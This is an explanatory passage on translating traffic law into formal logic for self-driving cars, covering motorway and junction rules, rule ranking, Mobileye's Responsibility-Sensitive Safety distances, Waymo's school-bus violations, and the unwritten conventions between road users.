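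Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the nine rules on more than 2,500 human-driven vehicles, each recorded for several seconds, mostly by drones over German motorways. They left out the rule on joining vehicles because the recordings showed no access ramps. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits, and about 5% braked unnecessarily. Only 37% obeyed all eight rules. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to only slightly more than the share of drivers who broke at least one rule, so the tailgaters and the speeders were mostly different people.

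These figures count breaches of the formal rules, not all of which would be prosecuted. The operator G requires the condition to hold at every moment, so a vehicle that is 10 centimetres too close for a fraction of a second breaks the safe-distance rule, whereas a German prosecutor would look for a sustained shortfall. The formula is lenient about reaction time, however, because it assumes 0.3 seconds and human drivers need longer. With a human reaction time, the failure rate would have been higher than 37%. Every vehicle satisfied the rules on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on the emergency lane, but only because the situations that trigger them never arose and a rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false.

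*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews the methods in this field, including signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a vehicle satisfies or violates a rule. If the rule requires a car to stay 11 metres behind its leader, a car 9 metres behind would score minus 2, and a car 1 metre behind would score minus 10. These scores separate minor violations from serious ones and help engineers compare two bad options, but engineers still have to decide whether a shortfall of 2 metres matters.

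Traffic rules for junctions are harder to translate into logic than those for motorways. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers five rules: stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. According to the paper, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and following too closely caused 16.1%.

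Their rule for stop signs shows how the past-tense operators are used. Whenever a car passes the stop line, it must already have stood still for three seconds, no more than a metre before the line. The German sign requires drivers to stop and give way, but the researchers again chose the three seconds and one metre themselves.

In recordings from two real junctions, about 90% of vehicles kept the stop-line rule, and nearly all gave way correctly. The 90% figure overstates compliance, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Some of the vehicles that did pass one rolled slowly through, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it. The paper also reports that about 18% of simulated vehicles violated the traffic-light rule, but these vehicles behaved at random, so the figure says nothing about human drivers.

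Testing a formula on recorded traffic can reveal that it is badly written, for instance if it flags nearly every driver for driving that looks normal, but can't prove that it is right. When 37% of drivers break the safe-distance rule, the formula may be stricter than the law or the drivers may be following too closely, and the recordings fit both explanations.

### Checking driving software against the rules

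Engineers can also apply formal rules to the software that drives the car. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations*, built a tool, AVChecker, that compares driving rules with the program itself rather than with a recorded drive. It extracts from the code the conditions under which the car would stop, wait or go, and translates them into logic along with the rule. A solver then searches for a situation in which the code would do something that the rule forbids. For a pedestrian crossing, the solver might find that the code makes the car yield to somebody already on the crossing but ignores somebody about to step onto it. (This example is invented, but it is the type of gap that such a search can find.)

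Zhang and colleagues applied AVChecker to two open-source driving platforms, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, using 28 rules about crossings, traffic lights, stop signs and junctions. They found 19 violations, seven of which could block traffic or create a serious risk of hitting a pedestrian. Existing tests had mostly checked general requirements such as avoiding collisions, so rules that apply only in particular situations had received little attention.

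That is a poor result for the two platforms, although it does not transfer directly to the robotaxis now carrying passengers, whose code is private. The method also depends on explicit conditions in the code, such as "if pedestrian on crossing, stop", which a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands does not contain. Engineers have to test the behaviour of such systems instead. *VioHawk* (2024) presents a tool that tests a driving system for violations of traffic law. The researchers used it to find nine previously unknown violations in version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo platform and eight in version 8.0. Developers had known about AVChecker's findings for three years by then, but many such faults evidently remained.

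### Translation by language models

Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous, and note that researchers often start with a subset such as motorway driving. A team of specialists typically encodes a small number of rules in one paper, such as five or nine. If language models could do this work, a developer might translate a whole traffic code and update the translation whenever the law changed.

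Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested this on 20 rules about one road marking, the solid white line, which they took from German court decisions. The model had to translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language based on facts and if-then rules. The prompt has four stages. The model first identifies who must do what, under which conditions and with what exceptions. It then describes the scene the rule assumes, such as two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. Next, it maps the result onto predicates, preferably from a list of 60 that the researchers supplied. Finally, it writes the code with an explanation that a lawyer could follow.

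With the four-stage method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced correct code for 15 of the 20 rules. It got 12 right when it received 19 worked examples instead of the four stages, and 11 when the researchers also simplified the English beforehand. A difference of three or four rules out of 20 is suggestive at best, and the researchers graded the answers themselves. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models, so a developer could probably get more than 75% of the rules right today.

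The errors are more informative than the score. One rule forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods failed to connect the narrow lane with the prohibition. Without the four stages, the model also changed an "or" to an "and" in a rule about lanes marked for going straight or turning left, so the rule would not have applied to most of those lanes. A better model may well avoid both mistakes.

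Other problems come from the target language. Prolog has no temporal operators, so the model tended to turn an instruction like "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end. The model also captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

Improving the model cannot remove vague terms from the rules. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model often wrote a predicate called "safe distance" without giving it a number. Zin and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the meaning but limits what a car can do with the code. Even a perfect translation would lack the number, because the rule doesn't give one. One of the 20 rules permits a driver to cross the solid line "only in exceptional cases", and the graders counted the four-stage translation of it as correct. The car behind the delivery van still can't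 use that translation until somebody decides whether a parked van is an exceptional case.

The choice of predicate can accidentally determine whether the rule forbids overtaking the van. In the paper's sample code, the ban on overtaking across a solid line applies when the vehicle being passed is "driving on" the same lane. That clause covers a van with its hazard lights on if "driving on" merely means being in the lane, but not if the software treats the van as not driving. German courts may have a good answer to this question, but the model could pick a convenient predicate from the list without taking that answer into account.

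### Checking a plan before the car carries it out

The formulas for motorways and junctions can show whether a completed drive broke a rule. A planner also has to check, before the vehicle makes a move, whether that move would break one.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a scene, creates a branch for each move open to the car and checks a rule separately on each branch. The sample rule requires a time-to-collision of more than two seconds, meaning the car would not hit the vehicle ahead within two seconds if both carried on as they are.

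In the test case, a car travelling at 5 metres a second is about to reach a fork. The vehicle ahead in the left lane is also travelling at 5 metres a second, and the one in the right lane at 2. Both are 5.5 metres ahead, measured bumper to bumper. The gap on the left stays constant, so the program reports that the car would satisfy the rule by going left. The gap on the right shrinks by 3 metres every second and closes after 1.8 seconds, so going right would break the rule. Each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is fast enough for a planner that compares many options.

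MakSafe also assumes that the surrounding vehicles will keep their current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues state that its verdicts hold only under that assumption. If the driver on the left brakes a moment later, the branch judged safe may become unsafe.

This makes the rule quite different from the German one. Both are meant to prevent the same crash, but they can disagree about an ordinary case of tailgating. If one car is 3 metres behind another and both are travelling at 108 km/h, there is no time-to-collision, so the following car passes the two-second rule. Under the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, it is 8 metres too close, because the formula assumes the leader may brake hard at any moment.

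In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide a highway into a grid of cells and add spatial operators to the logic, such as "in front" and "to the left". An engineer can then write "the cell to the left stays empty until the lorry has passed" without first defining positions in metres. They recommend the logic for offline work, such as generating test cases.

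### Rules that are clear and cars that cannot see

All these methods assume that the software has the correct truth value for each predicate. The drones that recorded the German motorways filmed every vehicle at once from above, but a car has to work out the same facts from the road, where other vehicles can block its view. In the example at 108 km/h, overestimating the leader's speed by just 1 metre a second makes the calculated safe distance nearly 3 metres too short. Manas and colleagues conclude that combining reliable perception, legal compliance and the need to justify decisions poses significant challenges.

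American school bus rules are a test case for translating traffic law into logic because they are about as clear as traffic law gets. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and wait, with exceptions mainly for traffic on the other side of a divided road. An engineer could write the core of the rule in one line. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the law on school buses with flashing lights, then uses a language model to generate a recommendation that the planner stop.

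In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. On that account, the car drove around the bus because it could not see that the predicate "the bus has its red lights flashing" was true, not because of a problem with the rule.

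Waymo cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas, as well as in Atlanta. By early December the Austin school district had counted 19 such incidents that school year, some of them after the company had updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that month to correct the fault. More incidents followed in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, opened its own investigation.

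Some of the buses must have been in plain sight, so a blocked view cannot explain all of this. Even with a clear view, the predicate is harder to evaluate than it looks. A flashing light is dark about half the time, so the software must use images from the last second or two to establish that it is off. It must also distinguish a school bus from other yellow vehicles and determine whether a median divides the road. The intersection rules of Maierhofer and colleagues avoid such problems by assuming an unobstructed view and leaving out buses and pedestrians.

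Developers can write the rule so that it fails more safely. The car could stop for any stopped school bus unless it detects that the lights are off, rather than stopping only when it detects flashing lights. In Atlanta, that version would have kept the car in the driveway. It would also leave cars waiting beside empty buses parked for the afternoon, so developers would need to add a condition that lets the cars proceed.

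A compliance monitor inside the car might not have detected the violation. If it relied on the same perception as the planner, it would have registered no flashing lights, not applied the rule and recorded no violation. The Austin district could count its 19 cases because its buses have their own cameras.

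## Ranking conflicting rules and defining caution by formula

A car with perfect perception and every traffic rule written in temporal logic could still get stuck behind the delivery van, because one rule forbids crossing the solid line, another forbids obstructing traffic, and no plan satisfies both. Some engineers rank the rules so that the software breaks the lower-ranked one when two conflict. But ranking "avoid collisions" first doesn't define how much risk of a collision is too much, so others have written formulas for how much room a careful driver leaves.

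### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranking method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the parts maker Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a violation score to each possible outcome, meaning the paths of the car and everybody around it. A score of zero means the outcome fully complies with the rule.

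Censi and colleagues assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule, so their method scores how badly it does so. If a 45 km/h speed limit scored 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car doing 50 would score no better by slowing to 46. They therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. The method treats no outcome as infeasible, because a car must still choose when all its options are bad.

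The software treats outcome A as at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, A scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, the highest-ranked rule on which the outcomes score differently decides the comparison, just as the first differing letter decides the alphabetical order of two words.

Suppose that the van will stay for ten minutes and that the oncoming traffic will clear in ten seconds. Three rules then give the following (invented) scores to three plans:

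| Plan | Collision | Seconds over the solid line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Let the traffic clear, then go round | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Go round at once | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Collision avoidance ranks first, so the car rejects the option of going round immediately. If the solid-line rule ranks next, the car waits ten minutes, because a line violation of 0 beats one of 5 and the car never compares the delays. If progress ranks above the solid-line rule, the car goes round after ten seconds, because a delay of 10 seconds beats one of 600. The two cases differ only in the order of these two rules.

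The nuTonomy team ran a similar comparison in planning tests for its research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle partly blocking the way. When staying in the lane ranked above leaving enough clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. With the order reversed, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room, which would be safer if someone opened the vehicle's door.

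A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If it leaves clearance and lane-keeping unranked, it can still rule out stopping permanently behind the obstacle, but it treats squeezing past and swinging wide as incomparable. Censi and colleagues see partial ranking as an advantage, because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose one option, so each developer has to complete the ranking before the planner can use it. In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a later variant that makes every rule comparable by priority from the start.

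Rulebooks are also hard to amend without side effects. A new rule is certain to preserve all of the car's existing choices only if it is ranked last. Safety rules usually belong near the top, so a developer who adds one after an incident may also change what the car does in unrelated scenes.

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited operating domain. The company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into about a dozen ranked groups. It considered the order of those groups open to discussion, except that human safety must come first. Censi and colleagues also wrote that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

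### Strict priority and weighted sums

Ranking progress above the solid line gets the car past the van, but the car would also cross the line to save half a second. Under strict priority, no breach of a lower rule, however large, can outweigh any breach of a higher one. With the ranks reversed, the car would wait until the van moved. Most drivers would do something in between, and a developer can imitate them by giving the first ten seconds of delay a score of zero. But somebody then has to choose how much delay to ignore, which is the decision the ranking was supposed to replace.

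The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the software multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If a second over the line adds 20 penalty points and a second of delay adds 1, going round the van adds 100 points for the five seconds over the line. The car therefore goes round whenever it expects to save more than 100 seconds. This is closer to what people do, but a weighted sum trades every score against every other, including safety against delay. If a collision adds 10,000 points, a 1% chance of one adds 100, so the car would accept that risk to save the same 100 seconds. With a heavier weight on collisions, the car would accept the risk only to avoid a longer delay, but it would still accept it if the delay were long enough.

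In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue for strict priority, which compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. They object to weighted sums because good weights depend heavily on the scenario, people misinterpret them, and scores in metres, seconds and km/h often need rescaling before they can be combined. A weighted sum also cannot select certain compromises. Suppose three plans have violation scores of 0 and 100, 60 and 60, and 100 and 0 on two rules. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme plans has a lower total than the compromise. This is a defect of weighted sums, but it does not favour strict priority, which would never choose the compromise either.

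Strict priority also works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule scores plans by their probability of collision, staying parked beats every other plan, because any movement carries some risk. The top rule therefore needs a level of risk at which it counts as satisfied, and ranking the rules cannot determine that level.

Developers can combine the methods. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum, which makes trade-offs within a rank gradual while priorities between ranks stay strict. When they did this in a test where the car had to change lanes near a junction, changing a single weight altered the car's path.

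### A planner that minimises violations in order

Strict priority was also slow to compute. The standard method finds the best score for the top rule, then the best score for the next rule among the plans that achieve that score, and so on down the list. Halder and colleagues found a way to do this in one step.

The planner first divides each score into bands, because strict comparison is too sensitive to tiny differences. Lower scores are better, so a plan that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next would beat one that scores 3.006 and 2. With bands, for example, 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit count as equally bad, and 10 km/h over counts as much worse. The planner then writes the band numbers in binary and joins them into a single number, starting with the top rule. Ordinary optimisation software can search for the plan with the lowest number.

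The running example is a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, with collision avoidance ranked first, progress second and lane-keeping third. A plan that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane gets 5, one that stays behind it gets 20, and one that collides gets 48. If progress and lane-keeping swap places, the same band numbers give 9 for passing and 5 for staying behind, so the car would stay behind the vehicle.

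The team tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark suite for motion planning. The rules ranged from avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances to limiting acceleration and keeping to a schedule. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. Solving for one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds and found no feasible plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods worked, their plans were almost equally good.

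The slower method failed that often partly because the team's implementation discarded every sampled plan that fell short on an earlier rule. A better implementation might fail less often, but it would still have to solve up to 12 problems in sequence.

The new planner is probably not ready for a car either. It took 0.38 seconds per plan on a workstation processor, but the simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so the planner would have been too slow for real traffic. It also planned only three seconds ahead, which is too short for passing the delivery van. An oncoming car 80 metres away would not reach the automated car within three seconds, so a plan to go round the van would score zero for collision, even though the whole manoeuvre needs 87 metres. Planning five seconds ahead would solve this, but Halder and colleagues report that computing time grows in proportion to the planning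 horizon, which implies more than 0.6 seconds per plan.

The choice of bands can matter as much as the ranking. In these tests the collision rule had only two values, satisfied and violated, so if a collision were unavoidable, the planner would rate a gentle bump and a fatal crash equally on that rule and choose between them using lower-ranked rules. The kinetic-energy score of Censi and colleagues avoids this problem. Halder and colleagues note that other bands are possible, and they had to tune the upper limits of the remaining scores by hand.

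They also recommend that a remote operator or an automated checking system approve any plan that breaks a rule before the car follows it. Without approval, the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. They have not yet tested the planner on real roads.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model defines how much risk is too much. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can be absolutely safe. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars around it all swerve into it. Human drivers therefore make assumptions about the worst that others will reasonably do,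 and RSS turns these assumptions into numbers.

The model formalises five rules of common sense:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

$$d_{min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{accel})^2}{2a_{rear}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{front}}\right\}$$

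The symbols mean:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$: the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ (rho): the response time, from when the front car starts to brake until the rear car does.
- $a_{accel}$: the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- $a_{rear}$: the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- $a_{front}$: the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

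This is the German motorway formula with the added pessimistic assumption that the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that a car may do anything within its limits during the response time, and that full acceleration is the worst case.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 20 metres at its original speed and 1 more because it accelerates. It then needs 60.5 metres to stop from 22 metres a second, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car instead brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the safe distance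 to 36.3.

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at this speed means 40 metres. The RSS distance can be well above or slightly below that, depending on the assumptions:

| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead | 36.3 m |
| Response time of half a second instead | 40.4 m |
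| No acceleration during the response time | 45.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead | 61.5 m |
| Front car treated as if it were standing still | 81.5 m |
| Two-second rule, for comparison | 40.0 m |

Unlike the RSS distance, the two-second gap does not depend on the front car's speed. If the front car is travelling at only 10 metres a second, the two-second gap is still 40 metres, but RSS requires 75 under its first set of assumptions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, say that fixed rules of thumb like this one can be too conservative or too optimistic.

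The choice between 4 and 6 m/s² is only partly technical. The 2022 introduction defines this parameter as the hardest comfortable braking of the rear car, while Koopman and colleagues define it as the car's minimum braking capability. Most cars can brake at more than 6 m/s² on a dry road, but a developer who enters 4 to make braking more comfortable needs 20 more metres of road in front of the car.

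### What the formula proves

RSS also defines what the car must do when the distance to the car in front becomes unsafe, for instance because the front car brakes. It may keep driving for the response time, accelerating no harder than the formula allows. It must then brake at least as hard as the formula assumes it will, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Mobileye calls this the proper response.

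The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction over time. A collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the proper response to prevent it. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The researchers proved that the model rules out collisions in the direction of travel, then transferred the proof to code that they could run in a simulator.

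In heavy traffic, the car calculates a proper response to each of the other vehicles separately and follows the strictest one. This keeps the computation manageable because the software never has to consider all the vehicles together.

RSS therefore guarantees that a compliant car will not cause a collision, provided that its assumptions hold, though other drivers can still hit it. If every road user complied and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

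The model can also be applied to the delivery van. In the model, two vehicles moving towards each other both brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. Suppose that both drivers respond within a second and may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, after which the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s². With the automated car at 4 metres a second and the oncoming car at 30 miles an hour, the safe distance is about 62 metres. To keep that distance until it is back in its lane, the automated car needs 62 metres on top of the 87 that the manoeuvre uses up, or about 149 in total. An oncoming car at 95 metres, which seemed a borderline case, is therefore clearly too close. If the oncoming driver can be expected to brake at 5 m/s², the total falls to about 133 metres, so the distance needed depends on how hard the oncoming driver should have to brake for the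 automated car's manoeuvre.

The guarantee fails if the physical assumptions are wrong. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded an outside review of RSS by Koopman and two colleagues, although one of the three worked for Intel. They list events that would invalidate the proof, such as a boulder that stops the front car faster than its brakes could, overheated brakes on the rear car, and a vehicle that cuts in too close. On a snowy road, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

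They also found a gap in the formula, which checks only that the cars don't overlap once both have stopped. Suppose the rear car is doing 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the front car is doing 20 m/s and can brake at only 5 m/s², and the response time is zero. The rear car needs 39 metres to stop and the front car 40, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains about 4 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide if they started any closer than that. Mobileye's proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, which excludes this case, and Koopman and colleagues published an extended formula that covers it.

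Variation in road conditions is harder to deal with. For two cars at 25 metres a second with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 to 727.2 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. The longest applies when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, and it would be unacceptable on a dry summer day. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and proving a safe distance for each. The car would estimate which set it is in, and the proof would hold only if that estimate was right. No formula for following distance can stop a car from driving onto a frozen bridge with the gap for a dry road if the car fails to recognise the ice.

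### Who bears the risk and the delay

Every parameter in RSS affects how risk and delay are divided between people. Take a lane of cars, each 4.5 metres long, travelling at 20 metres a second and keeping exactly the safe distance. Assuming that a following car will brake only gently gives a safe distance of 56.5 metres, which lets about 1,180 cars an hour through. Assuming hard braking shortens the distance to 36.3 metres and lets about 1,760 through, so the gentler assumption cuts the lane's capacity by a third. But the shorter distance leaves less room for error if the road is more slippery than expected, and the people in the car ahead share that risk without having agreed to it.

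Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The harder they assume the front car will brake, the more real situations the proof covers and the more timidly the automated car drives. They conclude that regulators should set the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry roads and ice. Mobileye also tried to make the trade-off less severe in a follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), which claims in its title to eliminate accidents without compromising traffic throughput and extends the safe distance to other braking patterns.

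The distances RSS requires are longer than a car physically needs to avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a way to generate dangerous test scenarios, attributes this to the response time and weak braking that RSS assumes. It also calculates the minimum distance for a car that reacts instantly and brakes as hard as it can. A car whose gap falls between the two distances has broken the RSS rule but could still avoid a crash, which makes such cases useful tests. Because these cases exist, a breach of RSS is weak evidence that a crash was about to happen.

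Regulators have not agreed on common values, but the industry has standardised the list of assumptions. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in common scenarios, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake and how long another driver may take to respond. It doesn't require developers to use RSS or set values for the assumptions. A developer who expects the front car to brake at 8 m/s² and one who expects 10 m/s² can both follow the standard, although in the example above their cars would keep distances that differ by 5 metres.

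Another objection concerns the word "responsibility". In RSS, a driver who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the resulting collision, so blame depends on the parameters. Suppose the automated car keeps its 56.5 metres, expecting braking of up to 8 m/s², but the front car has unusually good tyres, brakes at 10 m/s² and stops 5 metres sooner than expected. In the worst case, the automated car hits it at about 6 metres a second (23 km/h). The automated car did everything the model required, so by RSS's definition it did not cause the crash. An insurer, however, would probably begin by suspecting that it was following too closely.

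Rankings can also take blame into account. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one travelling the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When the rulebook gave avoiding collisions that were the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

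Many people would object to a car that swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane to make its own crash milder, since that vehicle's occupants had done nothing wrong. RSS likewise requires a driver to avoid a crash only if doing so doesn't cause another. The second rulebook may still protect the manufacturer at the expense of the people in the crash, and its ranking is only somebody's answer to a moral question.

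RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, so a compliant car can hit something it has failed to detect. Mobileye deals with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent systems detect each object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one death per billion hours. If two systems each fail once in about 30,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. That condition is hard to meet, because thick fog can blind cameras and lidar together. Koopman and colleagues add that there is always some probability, however small, of a run of bad measurements, and no proof about following distance can remove it.

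The developers' strongest reply is that all drivers rely on such assumptions and RSS at least states them. A regulator can read Mobileye's figure for how hard the car ahead might brake, dispute it and order a different one, whereas nobody can look up what a human driver expects. Rulebooks have the same advantage, since a member of the public can understand "progress above the solid line" without mathematics.

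It is less certain that the public will get that debate. Tennant and colleagues found that future road rules were being discussed in the "rarefied language of technological standards", although road rules have always favoured some users over others. The computer scientist who wanted to know the rules in advance also told them that self-driving systems "educate people", and asked why legislators wouldn't change the law to match his company's rules if those were good. Anyone may read a figure like 4 m/s², but few cyclists or bus passengers would recognise it as a decision about their safety or journey time unless somebody translated it into metres of road and cars per hour.

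## Unwritten rules between road users

By the RSS figures, the car behind the delivery van should not pull out unless the oncoming car is about 149 metres away. Human drivers often get past with much less room because the oncoming driver sees the van and slows down to let them through. No rule requires this courtesy, and it works only if the waiting driver realises the oncoming driver is slowing down for them and pulls out before that driver loses patience.

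Most drivers know they rely on such understandings. *The Ripple Effect of Drivers' Behaviour on the Road* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of drivers conducted with the tyre company Goodyear, in which 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten rules", and a majority thought it important to thank or acknowledge other drivers. *The ripple effect of driving behaviour* (Tennant, 2016) adds that 87% said they might be more likely to help another driver later in a journey if somebody had helped them.

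Drivers can agree that unwritten rules exist and still disagree about what they are. They may also overestimate their own courtesy, since most rate their driving as better than average. But they seem to take the rules seriously. *Sharing social space with strangers* (2015) reports that drivers may judge each other morally for breaches of etiquette as well as of the law.

### How a movement gets its meaning

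Many American junctions have a stop sign on every approach. Under the usual rule, the first driver to arrive goes first, and drivers who arrive together give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. It is also little help when two drivers disagree about who arrived first.

Drivers settle such cases by edging forward. One moves a metre, and the others take this as a claim to the next turn and hold back. The movement is a claim only because the others treat it as one. If another driver edges forward too, the first has to stop or keep going. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of arrangement a "convention", in which people follow a pattern because they expect everyone else to follow it.

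Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has used video of traffic to study these movements with Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) lists the five elements they identified: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or a preference. For instance, a cyclist who moves to the middle of a narrow lane is asking the drivers behind not to overtake.

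Unwritten rules also cover timing. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Michigan, asks whether an automated car joining a roundabout should wait for a gap of two seconds or five, and whether other drivers would find it too timid if it waited for a gap of ten. The shortest physically safe gap can be calculated, but how long other drivers will tolerate a car waiting depends on what they are used to in that town.

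The same signal can also mean different things in different places. Tennant and colleagues note that Italian drivers may flash their headlights instead of sounding the horn. In Britain, an oncoming driver's flash is usually an invitation, but a driver who flashes from close behind wants the car in front to move over. Software therefore cannot give the flash a single meaning, even within Britain.

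Pedestrians often look at the driver to check that the driver has seen them. In *Unexpected consequences of self driving cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines being unable to do this as a car approaches him on a narrow country road on a moonless night, and says he would climb into the bushes if necessary. When the driver's seat is empty, a pedestrian has the same problem in daylight and has to judge from the car's movement alone.

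### Automated cars on video

Companies publish little about how their cars deal with other road users, so Brown and his colleagues used YouTube videos. *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (Brown, 2017) describes a collection of 93 clips, totalling 10.5 hours, from the United States, Canada, Hong Kong and five European countries. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Only nine, totalling 11 minutes, showed Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's. Brown and Laurier (2017) used such videos in *The Trouble with Autopilots* to study how drivers communicate through the movement of their cars.

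The method comes partly from the study of conversation. Researchers replay a few seconds of video many times, write down who did what and in which order, and treat each response as evidence of how that person understood the previous action. *Walking with Robots* (2026) applies this approach to robots moving among people in a transit space, analyzing small sections of data in detail. Such work can explain how a misunderstanding arose, but it can't show how often such misunderstandings happen.

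In one of the 2017 clips, a Tesla driver in heavy traffic indicated left to make room for a pickup truck joining the highway. A driver in the left lane stopped accelerating to let the Tesla in. When Autopilot stayed in its lane, that driver concluded that the Tesla driver had declined the offer, and sped up again. Autopilot then changed lanes, cutting in front of them. The gap was still big enough by Autopilot's measurements, but it was rude to ignore the offer and then to cut off the driver who had made it.

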